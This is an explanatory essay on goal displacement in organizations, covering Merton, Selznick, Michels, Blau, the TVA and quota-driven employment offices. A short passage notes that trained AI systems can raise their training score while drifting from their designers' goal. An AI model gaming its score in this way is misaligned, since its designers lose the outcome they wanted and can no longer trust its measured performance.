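# Goal displacement: from Merton and Selznick to military readiness metrics and trained AI systems

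## What goal displacement means

A public employment office exists to find work for unemployed people. In one such office, managers judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed and very few applicants got jobs. V. F. Ridgway described the case in a 1956 paper on performance measures, which the accounting professor James R. Martin has summarized. Interviews mattered to the office only because they could lead to jobs, but once the managers counted them, the interviewers tried to hold more interviews rather than place more applicants.

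Sociologists use the term "goal displacement" for cases where a means or an indicator takes the place of the goal it should serve. An indicator, or proxy, is something people measure in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, finding someone suitable work is slow, and it is hard to tell which interviewer deserves the credit, but interviews are easy to count.

The idea comes from the study of organizations. In an essay first published in 1940, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1957) used it to explain why officials cling to rules, and Philip Selznick took up related questions in the same decade. In *Organizations*, a 1960s encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Charles Perrow called goal displacement probably the most widely noted feature of organizational behavior. Security scholars later applied the idea to armed forces, and artificial intelligence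 researchers now study something that looks much like it in machines.

Treating a means as an end can be reasonable. Any large organization divides its work so that one person's end is another person's means. In an employment office, for example, the interviewer aims at a good interview, the office manager wants interviews because they fill jobs, and the legislature wants filled jobs because they lower unemployment. The economist and organization theorist Herbert Simon called this a hierarchy of means and ends. He thought it made rational work possible, since nobody could weigh the purposes of the whole organization at every step. Treating a means as an end becomes a problem when the means stops serving the end and people keep pursuing it anyway.

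### What takes the goal's place

A rule can displace the goal it was meant to serve. Merton's official learns the regulations so thoroughly, and comes to care about them so much, that following them matters more to him than helping the person at the counter. But following a rule when it seems to do harm is weak evidence of goal displacement. Perrow pointed out that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees felt free to drop the rules and decide for themselves, from their own narrow view, what the organization was for.

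The daily work of keeping an organization going can also displace its goal. Recruiting members, raising money, paying salaries and settling quarrels can grow until the original purpose is a small part of what anyone does. Perrow's example is the Townsend organization, an American movement that campaigned on behalf of older people. As it declined, its leaders let it drift from political action to recreation, apparently because insisting on the cause would have weakened it further, and its members came to socialize. But some organizations put their goal ahead of their survival. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol, kept to its principles after prohibition failed, although returning to its broader welfare work might have saved it. Perrow judged that it was dying as a result.

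Measured indicators, like the count of interviews, can also displace goals. Martin lists other cases from Ridgway's paper. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases to fill it while harder and more urgent ones waited. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance. Both measures made people work, as intended, but some of the work was useless or harmful. Economists and computer scientists call a related tendency Goodhart's law: an indicator tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines are under pressure to raise it.

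Real cases mix these causes. The investigators' quota was a rule as well as a measure, and an agency that depends on an annual budget may have to raise its indicators to survive. It still helps to identify which cause displaced the goal, because the remedies differ. A better measure, for example, won't change how an official devoted to the rulebook behaves.

### How it happens

Knowing that interviewers rushed their interviews tells us little about what was going on in their heads. At least three explanations fit.

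An interviewer may have known that five-minute interviews place nobody, and held them anyway because the managers were counting interviews. This is gaming, or raising an indicator while knowing that the goal is not served. Another interviewer may have come to believe that a full appointment book meant good work, and taken pride in it. This is internalization, or coming to value a rule or an indicator for its own sake. Merton had this in mind when he wrote that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". A third interviewer may have cared about placements as much as ever but, with a queue at the door and a tally to fill in, never had time to ask what had happened to last week's applicants. This is attention substitution, and a line Merton quotes fits it well: "A way of seeing is also a way of not seeing". Immediate tasks or indicators take up the time and thought available, and the interviewer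 loses sight of the goal.

All three interviewers would hand in the same figures, so an observer could tell them apart only by seeing how they respond to a change. If the managers kept publishing the count but stopped rewarding it, the gamer would have no reason to rush and should slow down, while the other two may well carry on. Suppose instead that the managers kept the rewards but set aside an hour each week for interviewers to go through a list of applicants who are still out of work. The gamer would learn nothing new. The interviewer who is proud of a full book would probably find reasons why the list is unfair. The one who was merely swamped would be the most likely to change. Such clean tests are rare outside a laboratory, so most of the evidence is indirect: what people said in private, whether they hid what they were doing, and whether they defended the measure when they had nothing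 to gain from it.

Gaming may not fully explain goal displacement. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, later writers most often quote Ridgway's paper for the point that people tend to take even a measure that managers introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job. People have much less to gain from gaming a number with no reward attached, but they may suspect that a reward will follow, so this observation does not rule gaming out.

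One explanation can also apply at first and another later. One generation of staff might feel guilty about rushing interviews, and the next might learn from them that this is how interviews are done. The later sections discuss which of the three explanations the evidence supports in each case. In several cases, it supports more than one or does not settle the question.

### Weber and Michels

The German sociologist Max Weber, in work published in 1922, described bureaucracy as administration by trained, salaried officials with fixed duties, a clear chain of command, written rules and secure careers. The rules let officials treat like cases alike without asking a superior each time, and the secure careers kept them loyal. Weber thought this combination was "capable of attaining the highest degree of efficiency". In the article on theory in Blau and colleagues, Peter Blau remarks that it is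 not entirely clear whether Weber was describing real bureaucracies or saying what an efficient one ought to be like. Weber paid little attention to how the same features might go wrong, and Merton started from there. Weber's account does hint at the problem, since it describes how a bureaucracy develops a separate administrative staff to maintain the organization, who contribute only indirectly to its purpose.

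Robert Michels had written about such a staff in 1911, in *Political Parties*, from which the reading *Oligarchy* is taken. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which stood for socialist revolution and for democracy among its own members. Michels argued that practical needs would keep it from achieving either. Ten thousand people cannot run anything by meeting in a hall, so they choose delegates. In the party's early days a delegate kept his ordinary job and took little or no pay. As the work grew more complicated, the party needed full-time experts, and the members, who could no longer follow the details, had to rely on summary reports. Party office became a career, and from 1906 the party ran a school in Berlin to train officials. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found a post in the party or the unions as soon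 as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor.

The most important step is an argument that Michels found even on the party's radical wing. According to this argument, organization was the only means of reaching socialism, so the party organization carried the revolutionary content within it and nobody should put it at risk for the sake of mere democratic form. Once people accept this, protecting the party and pursuing the revolution look like the same thing. The leaders could then trade radical aims for moderate ones that would not provoke the state, and many of them could do it sincerely. Rossen Vassilev writes in *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* that Michels concluded the party had become an end in itself for its small elite.

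Michels is best known for a different claim, the "iron law of oligarchy", which says that every organization ends up under the rule of a few. This concerns who rules an organization, while goal displacement concerns what the rulers pursue, and either can happen without the other. A small clique may stay faithful to its revolution's goals, and the members of a democratic union may vote for a comfortable routine over the union's original goals. The best-known evidence against the iron law concerns only who rules. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman found in 1956 that the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, had kept a working two-party system among its members, with the help of many independent clubs and strong local branches. Critics have mostly objected to the claim that oligarchy is inevitable. Even an unfriendly reassessment, Jacobin's *Robert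 Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of professional functionaries.

It is harder to say which of the three explanations Michels had in mind. Tolbert and Hiatt report that he joined the party as a student, held administrative posts in it for several years, and came to see its leaders as cynics who preached equality while building an undemocratic machine. That would mean the leaders knew they were deceiving people. Yet he also writes that the party's schools widened the gulf between leaders and members "without wishing it", and the argument about revolutionary content seems like one that people believed. Michels knew the party from the inside and left it disappointed, which is a reason to trust his details more than his account of other people's motives.

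### Self-interest and deliberate change

The leaders in Michels's account also gained status and a living from the party. A short dictionary entry, *goals-displacement*, credits Michels with first noticing the phenomenon and adds that the new goals often serve the employees. But if every case were simply employees serving their own interests, the concept would add nothing to the idea of self-interest.

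In goal displacement, people put a means in the place of the organization's goal, pursuing something the organization asked them to do for the sake of that goal. This differs from pursuing private ends. A clerk who steals from the cash box is serving himself, but he has not replaced the organization's goal with a means to it. Nor does a parochial interest necessarily involve such a replacement. Security scholars use that term for an aim of a unit or a career that differs from the aim of the whole organization. A department may, for example, want a bigger budget for its own sake. Merton made a similar distinction. He accepted that vested interests explain part of officials' resistance to change, but thought that their pride in their craft perhaps explained more.

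Gaming is a borderline case of goal displacement. The interviewer who rushes to get a good appraisal acts from self-interest and still knows what the office is for. But the office's staff now spend their days producing interviews, so the goal has been displaced at the level of the organization even if no single member has lost sight of it.

Sociologists call a deliberate change of goals goal succession. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, was set up to fight polio and later turned to a variety of other diseases. This differs from goal displacement because the foundation took up its new aims openly, and nobody there had mistaken a means for an end. But Perrow pointed out that if the foundation's real goal was research on disease, only its means had changed. The same is true if the goal was to keep the foundation alive or, as Michels might have said, to keep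 its top executives in positions of prestige. Since any goal can be a means to some further goal, whether an observer finds displacement depends on which goal they start from.

Perrow also complained that many published examples of goal displacement had little to do with goals. Some were outdated rules or inefficient methods, and in others the researcher had held the organization to an unrealistic standard. The employment office example is open to this objection, because if the town had hardly any vacancies, slower interviews would also have placed few people. A convincing case therefore needs a goal that was set beforehand and some evidence that people kept to the means when another course would have served that goal better.

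Perrow's distinction between official and operative goals helps with the first requirement. An organization's official goal is its stated purpose, and its operative goal is what its daily decisions pursue. In a hospital he studied, the official goals changed only gradually, while the operative goals changed greatly as control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The hospital had concentrated on poor Jewish patients but came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles, and research became more important relative to teaching. A gap like this shows that the operative goals have shifted, but not that a means has become the goal, since the new administrators may simply have wanted a different hospital.

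### Armed forces and trained machines

Much of the later evidence comes from armed forces and involves two military terms, readiness and alert. Readiness is a force's ability to carry out its mission when required. Nobody can fully observe it except in war, so commanders rely on inspections, exercises and ratings. A force on alert keeps its weapons and crews prepared to launch at short notice. Alert is a means to readiness, and readiness is a means to deterring or winning a war, so either one can come to replace the purpose it is meant to serve.

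A trained AI system is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly scores what the program does and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score. The designers choose the score as an indicator of what they want, but it can diverge from their goal, as the count of interviews did. Words like "gaming" and "internalization" may not describe anything in such a system, since it may have no grasp of its designers' goal.

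## Merton and Selznick, 1938 to 1949

Merton's theory of why officials cling to rules grew out of his earlier work on why people break them. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) asked why some societies put pressure on their members to cheat and steal. He separated the goals that a society teaches people to want from the means it allows them to use, and argued that a society can stress either at the expense of the other. He thought Americans stressed getting rich and cared less about how they did it. He found the same emphasis on goals over rules in games, as when a football player secretly slugs the other team's star or a poker player deals himself four aces.

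Merton spent less time on the opposite imbalance, but it contains the beginnings of goal displacement. Some groups stress the permitted means so heavily that activities that began as ways to reach a goal are "transmuted into ends in themselves". Members forget the original purposes and follow the prescribed conduct almost obsessively, as in Merton's example of the bureaucrat. Such groups are stable and afraid of anything new.

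The article also lists five ways in which an individual can respond to a society's goals and means.

| Response | Society's goals | Permitted means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts |
| Innovation | Accepts | Drops |
| Ritualism | Drops | Accepts |
| Retreatism | Drops | Drops |
| Rebellion | Replaces with new ones | Replaces with new ones |

Ritualism is the closest of these to goal displacement, but it differs in two ways. The ritualist has absorbed the rules too thoroughly to cheat, finds success beyond his reach, and gives up on it while still obeying the rules. A clerk who stopped hoping for promotion years ago and still arrives at nine every morning would be an example. Unlike a group that forgets its purposes, he knows what he once wanted, and the goal he gave up was his own success rather than the purpose of an organization.

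Two of Merton's passing remarks help to separate gaming from internalization. He wrote that people who cheat at solitaire feel a faint unease, which indicates that they know the rules they are evading. By the same reasoning, guilt about how one fills a quota is a sign of gaming. In a footnote, he noted that a group may have a story that its rituals still serve some purpose, and he thought ritual had gone furthest where nobody told the story any more. So it may be revealing to ask an official why a rule exists. If he gives a reason, even a poor one, he still sees the rule as a means to something, at least in name.

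### From discipline to rigidity

A large organization needs its members to behave predictably. For example, a clerk who pays a pension has to trust that a clerk in another building followed the procedure when certifying the claimant's age. In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", Merton argued that this discipline works only if strong feelings support it. Officials have to care about doing their duty, working methodically and staying within their authority.

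The organization therefore encourages more of these feelings than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials' devotion then shifts from the organization's aims to the details of its rules. They learned the rules as a way of serving the public, but they come to see following them as good in itself. This usually does no harm, because most cases are the kind the rule-makers had in mind. But when a case arises that nobody foresaw, the same devotion that generally makes the office reliable leads the official to apply the rule as usual and defeat its purpose.

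The comparison with a bridge explains why officials might be too devoted, but not why they would be devoted to the rules in particular. An official with a strong sense of duty could just as well bend a rule to help a client. Merton argues that rules acquire great symbolic importance, and that the careers and working groups of a bureaucracy encourage this. Another, simpler reason may be that officials handle the rules every day and their superiors can check whether they follow them, while the organization's aims are remote and progress toward them is hard to check.

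Merton thought that officials seldom fully realize what has gone wrong unless they have already detached themselves from what the rules mean to them. His theory therefore describes officials who have internalized the rules and are not gaming them. It is hard to test by asking such officials, because they would say that they are doing their jobs well.

### Careers, colleagues and craft

Merton named several features of bureaucratic life that feed this devotion, including the graded career, in which officials rise by seniority through fixed steps of pay towards a pension. Someone with twenty years of service has a lot to lose and little to gain from a bold or irregular decision. According to Merton, officials adapt their thoughts, feelings and actions to the prospect of this career, and become timid and conservative. But an official could follow every rule to protect his pension while privately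 thinking many of them silly, so the graded career explains obedience to the rules better than devotion to them.

Because seniority limits competition for promotion, colleagues also feel that they share a common fate, and they may defend their position together at the expense of clients and elected superiors. Merton takes an example from A. Lawrence Lowell, a president of Harvard who wrote about government. If permanent officials felt that a new political chief did not respect their status, they held back detailed information and let him make mistakes for which he would take the blame. If he tried to dominate them, they brought him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. These officials understood the purpose of a briefing and deliberately used the rules to defeat it.

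Merton thought it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to explain such resistance by vested interests alone. He saw a pride of craft in officials, and he found the same pride among the pickpockets in the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's book *The Professional Thief*. They delighted in taking a wallet from the left front trouser pocket, which was risky but carried prestige. A thief interested only in money would presumably pick an easier pocket. The example shows people valuing a technique beyond the money it earns them, although prestige among thieves is also a reward.

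Rules can also gain a moral standing that their technical purpose does not justify. When an official gives someone personal treatment, colleagues speak of favoritism, graft or "apple-polishing", and Merton took these words as signs of injured feelings. This is among his better evidence for internalization, since people who merely put up with a rule have no reason to be indignant when someone else breaks it. It isn't conclusive, because favoritism also puts everyone else at a disadvantage, and they might resent that rather than the broken rule.

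Impersonal rules also cause trouble with the public. Officials sort people into categories, and clients who are sure their own problem is special feel badly treated. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange, where unemployed workers in London collected their insurance payments, some men complained that the clerks were abrupt and acted superior. A private firm notices when dissatisfied customers leave, but the unemployed had no other exchange to go to, so a public office could carry on for a long time without learning that its methods had stopped working.

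Merton also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", which means that a person's abilities can become blind spots when conditions change. The critic Kenneth Burke gave the example of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. When the farmer one day rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter, they come because of that training.

Merton treats trained incapacity and devotion to rules as parts of a single process, but they can occur separately. The chickens respond to the bell as they learned to, without any loyalty to it, and fail to recognize that the situation is different. An official could likewise fill in a form out of habit, with no feelings about it, and not notice that the case was unusual. His behavior would be closer to attention substitution than to internalization.

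### Bernt Balchen's citizenship

Merton used the case of Bernt Balchen to illustrate the extreme official, who never forgets a rule and so cannot help many of his clients. Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American admiral Richard Byrd, had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence in the United States. As a valued member of Byrd's American expedition, Balchen sailed to Antarctica under the American flag and stayed at a base called Little America, in a region that Americans had explored and occupied. The bureau of naturalization held that he had been out of the country and had not met the residence requirement.

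The residence rule presumably exists to ensure that new citizens have a real attachment to the country. Balchen had shown more attachment than most applicants by risking his life on an American expedition, but the expedition counted against him under the rule. The case fits the last step of the argument well, because an official applied a general rule to a situation its makers had not imagined and got an absurd result.

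The case fits the earlier steps less well. The bureau explained that it could not treat Little America as American soil without intruding on international questions over which it had no authority. That is a good reason, because naturalization clerks would be making foreign policy if they could decide which parts of Antarctica belonged to the United States. Merton himself attributes the outcome to strict respect for the limits of authority as well as to literal adherence to rules. The account he quotes does not describe how the officials felt. They may have revered the residence rule, or they may have thought it ridiculous in this case but believed that only Congress could make an exception.

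The rest of his evidence has the same weakness. Merton had not observed an office or interviewed its staff. He developed his argument from Weber's description of bureaucracy and took his illustrations from other writers (a brief account of a pilot, a study of London's unemployed, a book about thieves). He ended with questions for research, including whether bureaucracies make people rigid or attract people who already are. The answer matters because if rigid people simply prefer government jobs, their devotion has not shifted from the organization's goals to its rules. The essay offers a careful hypothesis and some vivid examples. Others, starting with Peter Blau in the 1950s, went into offices to test the hypothesis.

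### Selznick's agents

Philip Selznick studied under Merton at Columbia University. Betz's 1964 master's thesis on his theory of organization, *Philip Selznick*, traces his interest in unofficial behavior partly to this training. In 1943, when he was 24, Selznick published "An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy", which reaches a conclusion much like Merton's without relying on anyone's attachment to rules.

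Selznick begins with delegation. People who want more than they can achieve alone have to act through agents, as when union members elect a secretary. The members and the secretary then have different problems. Both want better wages, but the secretary also has to keep the office open, settle a quarrel between two branches, find money for the printer and hold on to his post. Because he has the skills and runs the union's daily operations, the organization tends to work on his problems, while better wages remain its official goal.

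According to the central passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, running an organization creates problems that have no necessary connection to its original goals and sometimes conflict with them. Daily work comes to center on "specific problems and proximate goals" that matter mainly inside the organization. These take up more and more of the members' time and thoughts until, "from the point of view of actual behaviour", they have replaced the professed goal.

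That last phrase limits Selznick's claim to what people do all day. He does not say that they have stopped believing in the goal. The secretary may speak sincerely about wages on Saturday after doing nothing about them all week. This is attention substitution, which requires no loss of belief. In Perrow's later terms, the operative goal has changed while the official goal has stayed the same.

A claim of goal displacement needs some way of telling displacement from ordinary upkeep, and Selznick's passage doesn't provide one. Every organization spends time on payroll and repairs. A union that spends half its week on internal business may be neglecting its members, or it may be doing what it must to bargain at all. Selznick gives no figures for how anyone divided their week.

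Size plays a smaller part in Selznick's account than in Michels's, which begins with a membership too large to meet in one hall. In another passage quoted on Quotewise, Selznick grants that size matters a great deal in real bureaucracies, but he does not consider it essential because he saw the same patterns in small organized groups.

Selznick's theory depends on agents' interests as well as their attention. Betz describes Selznick's "bureaucrat-leader", who wants to stay in office and builds up, consciously or unconsciously, a set of beliefs that justify his position. He comes to identify his own administration with the existence of the whole organization. He asks for more central control, and when members criticize him, he calls on them to submit to the collective interest. Selznick allows that the leader may do this consciously, pursuing a parochial interest while claiming to serve the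 common good, or unconsciously, having confused the two, much as Michels's party officials confused the party with the revolution.

### The evidence from the shop floor

Selznick's 1943 article drew on other people's research. In the best known of these studies, as he recounts it, Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson examined a factory department and found that the workers had built a social organization of their own. They formed cliques, followed leaders whom management had not appointed, and kept one another in line with sarcasm, ridicule and "binging", a punch on the upper arm. Nobody had planned this organization, which the men developed day by day as they tried to meet their own needs, but it still constrained them.

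Betz connects this to what Selznick called the organizational paradox. An organization has to coordinate its members as if each were only a worker with a fixed task, but they take part as whole people, with friendships and grievances, and resist being treated impersonally. The formal rules therefore create tensions, which members form groups to deal with. These groups keep the organization livable but also change the goals it pursues.

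The factory study is good evidence that informal groups exist and have power, but much weaker evidence for the claim about goals. The men in the shop had wanted some control over their working day from the start. The company had not delegated its direction to them, and their cliques had not begun as a means of making telephone equipment and then become an end. Selznick needed a case in which an organization's own policy had shifted, and he found one in the southern United States.

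### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, or TVA, in 1933 to develop one of the poorest regions of the country. The agency built dams, sold electricity and made fertilizer. Its leaders promised to work through state and local institutions rather than rule the valley from outside, and they called this the "grass roots" approach. Selznick did research at the agency in the early 1940s and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

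The book's main concept is co-optation. Selznick, quoted by Betz, defined it as absorbing new people or groups into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". He distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, the organization gives outsiders a visible role, such as a seat on a committee, so that they share the responsibility but little of the power. In informal co-optation, it gives way to outsiders who are already strong and shares real power with them without saying so.

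The TVA's farm program was a case of informal co-optation. The agency relied on the region's land-grant colleges, which were public colleges of agriculture, and the county agents they employed to distribute its fertilizer and advise farmers. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Many of the TVA's agricultural staff came from the colleges and shared their outlook. In return for giving the colleges a large say over farm policy, the agency gained allies with influence in Congress at a time when private power companies wanted to stop it from selling electricity.

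But the arrangement also changed what the agency did. At first it bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs to conserve the shore and keep it open to the public. It cut these purchases back after its agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private hands, which left much of the benefit of the new lakes to private owners. The same staff worked against other federal agencies in the valley, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped tenants and poor farmers. Because the program ran through the white colleges, the Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in it. The agency had set out to raise living standards across the region, but it came to defend the region's established farm interests.

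No single one of the three accounts of goal displacement easily explains this change. Nobody was gaming an indicator. Attention may have played some part, since the power program kept the agency's leaders busy and they were glad to leave farming to others. Internalization is a more plausible explanation. Working through local institutions began as a method, but the agency's staff came to defend it as a principle of democracy, even where those institutions did not represent the poor. Betz notes that the doctrine gave the TVA an identity, raised morale inside the agency and won support outside it. Staff who were proud of the agency because of this method would probably have been reluctant to give it up.

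But much of the change happened without anybody changing their mind. The agricultural staff had believed in the colleges before they joined the TVA and still did afterwards. The change was in who made the decisions. An agency can acquire new aims simply by taking on people who hold them, as it does when it needs those people's consent. Selznick said the agency had made commitments, meaning that its past bargains limited what it could do next. The staff's loyalty to the colleges, which was a parochial interest from the agency's point of view, became policy through this process.

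Some of it may also have been a sensible trade. If the TVA's directors gave up the shoreline to save the dams, they knowingly sacrificed a lesser goal to protect a greater one. Selznick stressed the consequences that the leaders had not intended, probably with good reason, since a concession on fertilizer need not have drawn the agency into fights with other departments. Still, his case for displacement is strongest on the shoreline, where the agency had adopted a policy, acted on it and then reversed it. It is weaker on living standards, because that goal was so broad that almost any farm program could be said to serve it.

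### How good was Selznick's evidence?

Selznick knew the TVA far better than Merton knew the bureau of naturalization. He read internal papers and talked to the staff, and he could follow a policy from its adoption to its reversal. In a passage that Betz quotes, he admits that relying on interviews, "gossip channels", working papers and participation may lead to error, but says there is no other way to do this kind of research. He calls the result a reconstruction, or a theory of the forces that "appear to have shaped" what the main participants did.

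The study also covered only one case, which Selznick had chosen with a theory in mind. He had no similar agency that did not work closely with the colleges, so he could not show what the TVA's farm policy would have been without them. The valley's members of Congress might have forced the same concessions on any agency that needed its budget approved.

Selznick's 1948 article "Foundations of the Theory of Organization" lists what an organization needs to maintain itself. Betz gives five items: security against outside forces, stable lines of authority and communication, stable informal relations, continuity of policy, and a shared view of what the organization is for. Achieving the organization's goal is not on the list. If these needs drive behavior, we should expect goal displacement in any organization under threat. But almost any lasting arrangement will seem to satisfy at least one of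 the five, so this general theory can explain a case after the fact much more easily than it can predict one. Betz reports that many critics accused Selznick of treating organizations as if they were real beings. Betz thinks this is a problem only where it prevents clear questions. It does in the case of the TVA, because saying that the agency needed security does not tell us whether its directors acted from calculation, acted from belief, or failed to notice what was happening.

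### Where the two accounts differ

Merton's official is too disciplined. He has learned the rules over a long career among colleagues who respect them, and he would resist anyone who told him to stop following them. He fails mainly in unusual cases. Selznick's agent may have very few rules, and he strays from the goal during ordinary work, by dealing with whatever is most urgent or bargaining with people whose help he needs. Merton's problem is likely to appear in old, secure organizations, and Selznick's in any organization that is struggling to survive, including a new one.

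The remedies differ too. Giving officials more discretion might help against rigid rules, but it would not help a secretary who already has plenty of discretion and no time. An assistant to handle the printer and the quarreling branches might help him more. Neither remedy would have restored the TVA's shoreline policy, which depended on allies the agency could not do without. When James March and Herbert Simon compared the two theories in 1958, they gave each its own chain of causes.

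The two main cases support this distinction. The TVA was less than ten years old when Selznick studied it, so hardly anyone there could have spent a career learning to revere its rules, and Merton's process probably doesn't explain what happened to its farm policy. The time pressures Selznick described do little to explain the decision about Balchen, because the bureau of naturalization noticed what was unusual about his application and considered whether Little America might count as American soil before turning him down.

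## Field studies and formal models, 1950 to 1970

In the late 1940s, Peter Blau tested Merton's theory by watching officials at work in two American government offices, a state employment agency and a federal agency that investigated businesses for breaking the law. His account of them, *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), was his first book and grew out of his dissertation, according to National Academies Press' *Peter Michael Blau*. Ridgway took two of the best-known examples of goal displacement from Blau's research, the hurried interviewers and the investigators with a monthly quota.

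### The employment agency

The agency's original count of interviews did little harm while employers were short of workers, because an interviewer could send almost anyone straight to a job. When jobs became scarce after the war, finding one for a client meant searching the files and telephoning employers, and the time spent on this lowered the count.

Managers then began to record eight quantities. They still counted interviews, but they added referrals (clients sent to an employer), placements (clients whom the employer hired), and the share of interviews and referrals that succeeded. Interviewers now had a reason to match people to jobs carefully, as the managers had hoped, but also a reason to compete for job openings.

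Employers usually telephoned to report vacancies, and whoever took the call was supposed to record the opening in a file shared by the whole section. But the interviewer who made a placement got the credit for it, so some interviewers kept new openings to themselves until a suitable client came to their own desk. A better applicant at another desk never heard of the job. These interviewers knew the rule about sharing and hid that they were breaking it, which suggests they were gaming the system.

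Blau compared two sections that did the same kind of work, one with seven interviewers and one with five. For each interviewer, he divided how often they sent clients to openings they had written down themselves by how often they would have done so if everyone had had an equal chance at every opening. A score of 1 would mean complete sharing. Scores ranged from about 1.8 to 4.9 in the larger section and from about 1.5 to 2.2 in the smaller one.

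The smaller, more cooperative section filled 67 percent of its openings, and the competitive section filled 59 percent. Yet hoarding helped individual interviewers in the competitive section, where their hoarding scores correlated strongly with their placement records (0.92). In the cooperative section the correlation was −0.20, so hoarding brought no advantage. Blau thought the difference arose because colleagues who shared openings with one another could leave a hoarder out, while a person who shared in a section where everyone hoarded lost placements.

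Both sections worked under the same eight counts, so the counts alone cannot explain the hoarding. Blau pointed out that the competitive section's supervisor relied more on the records when rating staff. He also noted that the interviewers in the cooperative section had more secure jobs, and that most of them shared an idea of good professional practice from their training. There was less hoarding where the supervisor relied less on the records, which is consistent with gaming. But the sections differed in too many ways, and had too few members, to show how much the supervisor's ratings mattered.

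The counts also did some good. Blau noted (in Blau and colleagues) that impersonal criteria can make officials so concerned with results that they set aside their feelings about clients. An interviewer who disliked a client still wanted the placement. In this respect, a narrow concern with the indicator served the agency's duty of equal treatment better than the interviewers' own judgment might have.

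Performance records also changed how supervisors and staff dealt with one another. Blau observed in a later article, *Formal Organization*, that such impersonal controls tend to reverse the flow of interaction. A supervisor who no longer has to keep telling staff to work harder can wait for them to ask questions. The supervisor may then hear less about how staff achieved their figures, although Blau's abstract does not draw that conclusion.

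### Insecurity or devotion?

Merton thought officials became rigid because they cared too much about the rules, but Blau thought insecurity explained more. In his view, officials who were unsure of their standing with superiors and colleagues followed the rules to the letter to avoid blame, while those who felt safe could adapt a procedure to the case.

Much of Blau's evidence came from the federal agency, where agents were supposed to take difficult questions only to their supervisor. But the supervisor also rated them, and asking often made an agent look incompetent, so they quietly asked one another instead. This broke the rule but improved the work, because agents who could consult a colleague made fewer mistakes and worried less. Blau found that agents who were confident of their ability and their place in the group were more willing to depart from routine, while anxious agents clung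 to it.

The two theories make different predictions about which officials will be most rigid. If years of training and habit make officials love the rules, the longest-serving should be the most rigid, and more security should change nothing. If rigidity comes from fear, newcomers and weak performers should be the most rigid, and they should become more flexible as they gain confidence. Merton blamed the pension and the promotion ladder for making officials timid, whereas Blau thought a safe job made people more willing to use their judgment.

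This disagreement is partly about what counts as security. An official with tenure and a pension cannot easily lose the job but may still fear a reprimand that delays the next promotion, and Blau's explanation fits that official too. It is a weaker explanation of the indignation that Merton described among officials who see a colleague do someone a favor.

Blau's alternative also matters for understanding motive. Frightened officials have not necessarily internalized the rules, and may think some of them foolish. They are not quite gaming an indicator either, if they have never considered whether a different decision would serve the client better. Unlike Merton, Blau had the great advantage of having watched the people he wrote about, but he watched only two offices and could not make anyone more or less secure to test the effect.

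### Three loops

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon restated the theories of Merton, Selznick and Alvin Gouldner as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. All three theories begin with a demand for control from the top. Managers respond with a device that partly works but also has an unintended effect, which leads them to use the device more. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, who drew heavily on their analysis in "The Bureaucratic System of Organization", called such a loop a "vicious circle".

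In Merton's loop, managers want reliable behavior, so they issue standard procedures and check that staff follow them. Staff come to value the procedures for themselves and sort cases into a few categories, without looking for other ways to handle them. Their decisions become predictable, as intended, but clients with unusual problems complain. Officials can most easily defend decisions that follow the manual, so the complaints make them rely even more on the rules that caused the complaints.

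In Selznick's model, managers delegate authority to specialized departments. The specialists get better at their work, which encourages more delegation. But each department also develops its own interests and beliefs, and departments start to fight over policy. Decisions then serve the departments' aims more than the organization's, and managers respond to the poor results by delegating to still more specialists. In Crozier's account, specialization also makes experts narrower and more conscious of belonging to a caste, and outside economic interests reinforce this effect.

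The remaining loop comes from Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of an American gypsum company with a mine and a factory. A new manager who replaced a lenient one did not know the informal understandings that had kept the place running, so he relied on official rules. Impersonal rules appeal to both sides, because a foreman who points to a notice on the wall seems less like a bully than one who gives orders. But when the rules specify when to arrive and how much to produce, workers also learn the least they can get away with. Those who care little about the company's aims do only that much. Management sees the poor results and supervises them more closely, the workers resent it, and management adds more impersonal rules to reduce the tension.

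The minimum standard in Gouldner's loop becomes the target, which looks like goal displacement. But the workers never shared the company's goal, so they did not forget it in the rush of work, and they have not come to value the rule for itself. Gouldner also found that foremen and workers both used the rules to bargain, since either side could insist on a rule or agree to ignore it. Crozier thought Gouldner should have made more of this finding. Using rules to bargain is a strategy, which theories about feelings and habits tend not to account for.

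Crozier raised another problem, mainly with Merton's account. If rules cause trouble and trouble causes more rules, offices should get steadily worse until they collapse. He also asked why managers stick with a method that fails. Selznick had a partial answer for the Tennessee Valley Authority, where sharing power with opponents and spreading a common doctrine kept conflict within limits. Gouldner argued that a change of manager starts a new round of rule-making, which may later subside. Crozier found Gouldner's explanation unsatisfying because every organization changes its managers, but organizations differ greatly in how badly they work.

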